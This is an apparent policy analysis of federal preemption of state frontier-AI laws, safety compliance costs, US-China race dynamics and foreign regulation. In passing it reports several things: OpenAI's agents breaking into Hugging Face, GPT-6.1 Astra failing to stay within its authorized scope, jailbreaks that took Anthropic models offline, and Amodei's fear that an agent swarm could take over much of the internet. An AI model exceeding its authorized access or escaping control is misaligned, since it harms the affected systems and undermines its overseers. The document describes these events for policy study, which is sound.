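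In July the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Trahan's official summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statutes the clause targets, which suggests that it would reach laws already in force despite the word "new".

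One supporter quoted in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first verifier with capacity to take clients. If the state laws lapsed on enactment, developers could go a year without any legal duty to have a safety framework.

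On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary that turns the ban into a federal floor, a minimum that states can exceed. A federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports would override California's 15 days, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. It is harder to decide which law is "more protective" when one requires fast, brief reports and the other allows more time but requires more detail. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide.

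A floor would also leave much of the variation companies want to avoid. Developers usually sell the same model nationwide, so they would have to meet the strictest state's requirement on each point, and one large state could in effect still set the rule for everyone.

### One national rule or several

Supporters of a single national rule object to that power. Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A cyberattack or an engineered virus would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

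Schruers argues that states may define AI products differently and that the resulting costs fall hardest on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the CCIA economist's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster without state rules.

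The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it gives little support for displacing the three frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers and use nearly the same definitions. Small businesses have a stronger complaint about conflicting state rules on hiring software or age checks, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy", and their frontier laws are a good example. California first required developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York then shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. The June federal draft used California's 15-day deadline, but the July bill adopted a 72-hour deadline and kept the audits. Congress would have had less to build on if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

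The comparison with a laboratory has limits. An experiment works best if its failures stay small, but the same few companies must obey every state's frontier law, so a mistake in one state could affect models used everywhere. States also cannot learn much from nearly identical rules or secret incident reports.

Preemption's effect on safety depends largely on whether a strong federal rule is already working when the state laws are preempted. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own. Preemption would then reduce safety only slightly. The ten-year moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

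Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January must start again. At the panel on December 1, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session.

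## What safety requirements cost developers

Safety requirements can cost a frontier developer money by taking up staff time on reports and audits, using computing power for tests, delaying releases, and forcing disclosures that help competitors. Official estimates usually cover only staff time, which is a small expense for a company that spends billions on a model. Delaying a major release by a month can cost hundreds of times as much as the staff time.

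### Staff and paperwork

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is one of the few detailed estimates of compliance costs for frontier models. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted strict rules, based its estimate on the most demanding draft of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), outside evaluators (about €101,000), and documentation and a quality management system (€360,000). It assumed that larger models would take longer to evaluate.

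| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Training compute rises a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the compliance cost rises by only about 70 percent. The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of chips, which a developer can use again for its next model. Compliance would add between 2 and 3.4 percent to the €41 million that The Future Society assumed for a year's staff costs. The estimate leaves out delay and the safety testing developers already did. The EU also changed the draft before passing it.

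Most other European estimates are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for each system costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17 percent of development costs. That percentage makes little sense for a frontier model, because 17 percent of GPT-4's €457 million development cost would be about €78 million, enough to employ almost 400 compliance officers for a year at €200,000 each.

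In the United States, the Commerce Department expected Biden's proposed reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that trade groups called this far too low. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would also have required a company that no longer met the thresholds to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

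Rinehart used the same method for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year, for a version of the bill that still included third-party audits. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage in one of California's official assessments, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. That is less than 0.06 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the law's heavier duties now begin. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart calls his earlier ones "heroic", but the work would have to take about 18 times as long as the highest estimate for the cost to reach 1 percent of that revenue.

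California's legislators had even less information about developers' costs when they considered SB 53. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimates that the state's Justice Department would need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, but gives no figure for developers.

California commissioned an estimate of what businesses would pay under its new privacy rules, including rules on automated decisions. Rinehart put the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. This appears to be about ten times too high, because the state's economists expected $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each later year, or about $3.1 billion over ten years. The rules apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, so neither total is a good guide to what frontier developers would pay.

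The extra cost of the frontier laws may be lower than any of these estimates, because developers already do much of what the laws require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state proposals that became law mirror industry practice, while more ambitious ones failed. Differences between states add some work. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's. But a developer that meets New York's deadline can send much of the same report to California.

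### Computing power

The computing cost of a safety rule depends on whether it requires tests of a model or continuous monitoring of its use. Suppose one run of a long task costs $100. Testers need 3,000 runs to show that a harmful behavior occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the test would cost $300,000 regardless of how many customers the model has. A developer would pay that again for each kind of task it tested and each major version of the model.

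Monitoring costs grow with use. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing use, so monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost about $200 million. Because OpenAI already chose to do this, a rule requiring the same monitoring would cost it little extra, but a competitor without such monitoring would face a large new expense.

### Delayed releases

The cost of delay depends on how much a new model would earn. For example, if a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a new model would add 10 percent, or $5 billion a year, a 30-day delay would defer about $410 million ($5 billion × 30/365). The figure would be about $190 million for the 14 days that some in the industry wanted in the June 2026 order, and about $1.2 billion for the 90 days in an earlier draft.

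A 30-day government review defers at most $410 million in revenue if it runs alongside the developer's own testing. A developer that needs 20 days for its own final tests could not have released the model during those days anyway, so the review would add only ten days and defer about $137 million. If the developer needs 30 days or more, the review adds no delay unless it finds a problem.

Deferred revenue also differs from lost profit because the developer saves the cost of running the model during the delay. If the model then sells for as long as it would have without the delay, most of the revenue arrives a month later. The developer loses the full $410 million in sales only if its next model replaces this one on the original date. It could lose more if customers switch to a competitor during the wait and don't return.

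A deadline for government testing limits how long the testing can delay a model's release. Under both the federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed and Gottheimer's bill, developers could release a model if the government's testers missed the deadline, so they would know the longest possible wait in advance.

In 2026 developers accepted delays of similar length that no law required. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models practice) for several weeks. OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

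These pauses suggest that the largest developers can tolerate a few weeks' delay when they see a serious problem, but they don't show that a routine review would disrupt them as little. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to do it and put its engineers on other work, and a two-week pause in training may not delay the release by two weeks. A mandatory review would apply to every covered model, including those with no problem. A bad test result also doesn't always stop a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

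### Secrets and the advantage of size

Disclosure is the hardest of these burdens to measure in money. A published safety framework might show competitors how a developer trains or protects its models. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and Biden's proposed rule would have kept companies' reports confidential. Redaction reduces that risk but leaves outsiders with less information to check.

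Disclosure requirements do the most commercial harm to the company with the most valuable secrets, usually a leading developer. They may even help a newcomer compete, because it can learn from the leader's published tests and safeguards.

Much of the cost of paperwork is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A yearly cost of $1.5 million is 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 15 percent for one that earns $10 million. Investors' warnings about startups are therefore reasonable when a rule covers startups, but any company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can also afford a few compliance staff.

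A delay costs developers of any size roughly the same share of revenue, but a new developer with no revenue still has to pay for staff and chips while it waits. A month's delay that a company with other products might tolerate may be dangerous for one that is about to run out of money. Government testers could reduce this disadvantage by giving small developers the same early access to testing as large ones.

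Vague rules can also favor incumbents, because large companies have lawyers to interpret them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with broad principles and make them more specific as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, which is more plausible for Google than for a new competitor. Specific rules would give the new competitor more certainty, but they may become outdated and encourage companies to do only what the rules require.

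### The $600 billion estimate

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA estimated that preemption would save the US government $600 billion through 2035, far more than any of these costs. Cheaper contracts would account for $39 billion of the savings. CCIA assumed that preemption would increase federal contractors' use of AI by 20 percent and that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. It multiplied the two to get 3 percent, then applied that to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services.

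The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and CCIA counted 17.3 percent of that extra output as federal revenue. But Arnon compared an economy that uses AI with one that does not, and his projection does not depend on preemption. CCIA credited preemption with the entire gain, as if AI would add nothing to GDP under state laws.

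Arnon's own "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA expects more revenue from preemption alone than Arnon expects in savings from all AI. CCIA assumed that preemption would raise contractors' AI use by 20 percent. If that were correct and held throughout the economy, and the gains were proportional to use, preemption would account for one sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion.

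The total also depends on which forecast CCIA uses. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, using different figures for growth and productivity.

### Investment, launches and location

Several business groups have predicted that AI rules would drive away jobs. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced it before it took effect, so nobody could test the projection.

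In an analysis published by the California Chamber of Commerce, Encina Advisors (2024) suggested that companies might leave California because of SB 1047, an earlier frontier model bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. To show what was at stake, the firm cited an "AI-related" industry with about 111,000 employees and $24 billion in wages. But the official category it used covers research across the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of those jobs have nothing to do with AI.

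SB 53 gives developers little reason to leave California, because they would also have to give up their customers there to avoid the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, kept releasing frontier models in the state in 2026 after the law took effect. This counts against predictions that developers would leave immediately, though the law may still have affected where companies chose to expand.

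The evidence is clearer that European privacy and competition rules have delayed launches, but those rules were not about frontier safety. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, about two months after opening it to most of the world, because Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns. In June 2024 Apple blamed EU competition law for holding back its AI features. A month later Meta said it would withhold models that work with images as well as text, citing unpredictable European regulation. Its dispute with regulators concerned the use of personal data for training.

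These delays all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They show that legal uncertainty can keep a product out of a large market, but not how much a duty to test for dangerous capabilities costs. Companies may also blame a law for a delay that has other causes. A better study would compare the gap between American and European launch dates for the same developers before and after August 2025.

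The EU's 2018 privacy law provides stronger evidence that regulation can reduce the number of new products. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. But the law applied to nearly every app that handled Europeans' data, however small the developer. The frontier laws leave out small developers, so their effect on new companies should be much weaker.

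### The cost of incidents

Safety requirements can also save developers money if they prevent incidents. Better containment might have prevented both the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the pause that followed in August. Anthropic had to switch off two models for 19 days in June after partners warned about jailbreaks. In the earlier illustration, losing a product that earns $5 billion a year for 19 days would cost about $260 million in sales, nearly two-thirds of the cost of a 30-day delay. Customers may also be angrier about losing a product they already depend on than about waiting for a new one.

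Other people's losses could be far greater. There appears to be no public estimate of the damage from the Hugging Face break-in, but older cyberattacks give a sense of scale. NotPetya, malicious software that spread through a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. Suppose ten developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance. That $20 million would be worth paying if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by at least 0.2 percentage points.

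If a rule also delayed one major release by 30 days each year, which could cost up to $410 million, it would have to reduce that chance by as much as 4.3 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much any current safety requirement reduces the risk. Cheap requirements such as incident reporting can be worthwhile even if they prevent little, but a mandatory delay needs much better evidence that the tests will find dangers the developer would have missed.

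## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

A delay that a company can tolerate may still worry a government that measures its lead over China in months. People who oppose safety rules for this reason usually argue that the country that leads in frontier AI gains a lasting advantage. They say safety rules give that lead away, because the rules slow the country's own developers and its rivals will not slow down too.

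The conclusion that safety rules make a country lose its lead also depends on the rarely stated assumption that the slowdown is large compared with the lead. If a country is seven months ahead and the rules delay it by two weeks, it is still about six and a half months ahead.

### What the leader would win

*The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, argues that whoever controls a superintelligent model will gain a "decisive and possibly irreversible advantage". If AI systems can build better successors, a small head start might keep growing.

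So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, partly by learning from American models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop AI development while China continues, but he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

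A rival might also act to avoid losing. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes a paper in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors predict that countries would sabotage a competitor's attempt to build superintelligence. Experts at the research institute RAND doubted this, because cloud computing leaves no single site to attack and a rival would struggle to tell how far the work had progressed.

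### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. Their model has *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and three other quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ for each team. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
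- Safety, *s*, is each team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The team with the highest score, its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

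Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and *e* is 1, so each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the weaker team could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.1. The weaker team would take that risk because losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, the gap between their capabilities, so that its rival could not get ahead even with no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 percent.

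When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead makes the leader more careful until it reaches that maximum.

The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerns information. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these averages over all possible capabilities:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
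|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rival's capability has an even chance of winning, and with these numbers cutting safety adds at least as much danger as advantage. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind risks losing if it is careful. This lack of knowledge reduces the danger less when more teams compete. With five teams and the other numbers unchanged, the chance of disaster is 60 percent even if no team knows anything about capability.

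In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that researchers knew almost nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's models on the day of release. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race implies that public rankings make the race more dangerous.

By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once, while firms that have agreed to go slowly need to see whether the other is complying. Information about a rival may encourage corner-cutting in an unrestrained race and still be essential to any agreement to slow down.

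### Later models

In the 2013 model, each increase in safety reduces progress by the same amount. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) lets that reduction vary. Two teams must complete a fixed number of steps, and a team that ignores precautions moves faster by some multiple. If the multiple is 1.5, a careless team finishes 30 steps in the time a careful one takes to finish 20. If it is 1.05, the careful team is only one or two steps behind when the careless team finishes 30, and even a small risk of disaster could outweigh the benefit of being careless.

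The multiple could even be below 1 for AI agents. Weak control of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, kept OpenAI from making a planned release. In economic models where customers pay more for safer AI, developers also have a reason to be careful while competing.

Gan models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. A catastrophe would hurt all three, but each considers only its own loss, and developing advanced AI early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

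Gan again assumes the 75 percent figure, and he set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so his model is more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. In the model, if one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. Audits like those in the White House Accord do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 54 percent.

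In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. That matches the weaker team's behavior in the 2013 model. Officials may behave similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

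The 2013 model leaves out much that matters to a government. In it, followers cannot copy the leader, no regulator can punish carelessness, and nobody earns money from the second-best AI system. Every disaster in the model is total, whereas the incidents of 2026 were small enough for developers to learn from. Neither this model nor the later ones measure how much time a real developer saves by skipping a particular test, which is the figure legislators would most like to have.

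### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from a few months to more than a year, mainly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Estimated US lead |
|---|---|
| Dates when comparable models became public | About 7 months on average |
| The same, allowing for models that US companies hold back | About 9 months |
| What the US advantage in computing power alone would produce | About 13 months |

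The figures come from *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The seven months are Epoch AI's estimate. ChinaTalk considers it too low because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two extra months are the writer's guess. The survey of developers that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose could give the government a better estimate.

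IFP produced the estimate of 13 months. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the latter rent abroad. IFP used past improvements in AI to convert that ratio into time, then estimated that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months through distillation. That leaves a lead close to Epoch's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk notes that evidence on distillation is scarce.

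Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's best models lag by "several months or more". He said the United States clearly led in mathematics, coding and long tasks for agents. He also said Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

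Benchmark scores can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index reported that in early 2025 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 1.7 percent on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Two chatbots may answer a short question almost equally well even if one is far better at a day's programming. A gap in points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, since scores rise faster on some tests than on others.

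A country can therefore have a large advantage in computing power but only a modest lead in models. Followers can avoid the leader's mistakes, buy training data later at lower prices and use methods others have already proved. Chan adds that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers have made advances of their own, especially in efficiency.

### What a wait would cost

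ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, so the lead there may be shorter than average. Suppose it is four months, or about 122 days. The review periods that officials and companies discussed for the June 2026 order were 14, 30 and 90 days. Dividing each by the length of the lead gives the share it would use up:

| US lead | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
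|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11% | 25% | 74% |
| 7 months | 7% | 14% | 42% |
| 9 months | 5% | 11% | 33% |

These shares assume that the review does not overlap with the developer's own testing. Even in the table's worst case, the United States would still be about a month ahead.

How much a required wait before each release reduces a country's lead depends largely on whether it also delays development of the next model. Suppose the wait is 30 days. If the developer still starts its next model on schedule, every release comes 30 days late, and the lead in released models shrinks by 30 days in total. If work on each model starts only after the previous release, a developer with a six-month cycle would lose 30 days four times in two years, or 120 days, which is almost all of a four-month lead.

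Rules that limit computing power would slow development itself. The 16-fold American advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds a little over three months (13 months ÷ 4), so halving American computing power would use up almost half of a seven-month lead. Gan's model gives a similar delay of about four months, with a company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent taking 22.1 months to finish instead of 18. The delay is no longer than that because the company's total computing power keeps growing while it works.

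The claim that rules slow development is therefore roughly right for a cap on computing power, mostly wrong for a duty to publish a safety framework, and somewhere in between for a short review before release. By the estimates above, none of these rules would eliminate the United States' whole lead, though a 90-day wait and a cap together could eliminate most of it.

### Whether China would slow down

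If American companies delay a model's release for six months, Chinese developers might slow down because they have no access to its outputs during that time. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap in capability and might widen it, while limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

That conclusion depends on how much China still learns from American releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese companies would lose less from a delayed release, but they would find it harder to keep up even without one. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, however.

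Chinese policy gives less weight to being first than American politicians often assume. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and do not aim for artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies concentrate on models that are cheap to run, partly because American export controls limit their access to chips, and many publish their weights so that anyone can use them. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones. The government is also backing robots, a priority for its new $138 billion venture capital fund.

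China's government wants AI used throughout its economy, which suggests that China and the United States are not competing for exactly the same thing. China still might not match an American slowdown, because DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building general intelligence and the government would welcome better models. But the United States could fall behind in using AI even if it stays ahead in capability. Delaying frontier releases by a month would have little effect on adoption, which depends more on price, trust and how easily businesses can adapt a model.

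Chinese institutions have also done serious work on frontier safety, although the country's binding rules mostly address content and security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" at which developers should take extra precautions, and "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release. In December 2024, seventeen leading companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had promised to assess models before releasing them.

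People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), though it does not represent those companies' official positions. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut them down. The framework and the promises are also voluntary. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Chinese experts take these dangers seriously, but there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has held back a frontier model because of them.

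The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, the first since 2024. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the news agency IANS. The channel could be valuable if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether it was an attack. But the agreement, as IANS describes it, does not limit what either country builds.

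Trump said on September 29 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Beijing has been wary too. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to slow AI down and to keep advanced chips from China, and Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the plan in those terms. China is unlikely to agree to an American proposal that asks it to cooperate and accept second place.

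### Protecting a lead and spending it

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, summed up the administration's view when he said that "the risk of not being first is high". India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead in AI* reports his fuller statement, in which he said that being first would help the United States deal with AI's risks. The 2013 race model partly supports him, since a team with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. But the leader in that model is safer only because it gives up some speed, so a country that never uses its lead to take more care gets no safety from it.

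Some safety requirements protect a lead by making a model's weights harder to steal. A rival that steals them gets the result of months of work in an afternoon. Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" in an interview reported by Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He cited an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but he did not say that a foreign state was involved.

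Suppose a security rule delayed American developers by 30 days, and a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. Measured only in time, the rule would break even if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 14 percentage points (30 days ÷ 213 days). The real break-even point is probably higher, because a thief also needs enough chips to run the model and the victim may soon have a better one. But most security work does not require developers to stop for a month, so the expected benefit of a rule often outweighs the delay.

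Amodei wants to use some of the lead to make AI safer. He argues for what he calls pacing the frontier because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do if it behaved badly. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models are capable enough to do that, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

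His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic has promised to do this whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as it can be verified. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the follow-up essay adds a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

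A delay of a year or two would be longer than the United States' lead of seven or nine months. Amodei therefore combines pacing with measures to widen the gap, and wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If the United States could stop China from learning from its models, a lead of 13 or 14 months would cover about one year of delay. A second year would probably need China's agreement, unless pacing slowed American progress without stopping it.

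Widening the US lead over China is difficult. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and has held off on tougher action against smuggling and distillation. Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Chan warns that export controls have also pushed China to make its own chips, which made up 41 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023. Controls may therefore give the United States more time for safety work in the next few years but leave it with a stronger competitor afterward.

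## How other governments strike the balance

The United States has to consider how a safety duty would affect its own companies' lead. Most other governments host no frontier developer, so a duty on frontier models places little burden on their own companies. Their risk is that a foreign developer will keep its model out of the country instead of complying. A government can ask for more when the developer would lose a lot by leaving its market.

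| Government | Binding duties aimed at frontier models, early December 2026 | Largest fine | Developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mistral |
| United Kingdom | None | None | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company |
| China | None, but public services must register and pass a security assessment | None for frontier risk | Several, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |
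| South Korea | Yes | 30 million won, with no fines before January 2027 | Three teams in a state competition |
| Japan | None | None | None at the frontier |
| Canada | None | None | Cohere, behind the frontier |
| Australia | Proposed | Not yet set | None at the frontier |

### The European Union

The European Union has about 450 million people and one prominent developer of large general-purpose models, the French company Mistral. The AI Act's requirements for frontier models therefore fall mainly on American companies that want European customers.

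The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute passes a threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

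The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who compare the Code with Chinese rules, list the four dangers in its safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a developer has to write a framework that sorts models into tiers by what they can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. The developer also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, so that officials have time to prepare.

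The Code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California usually allows 15 days.

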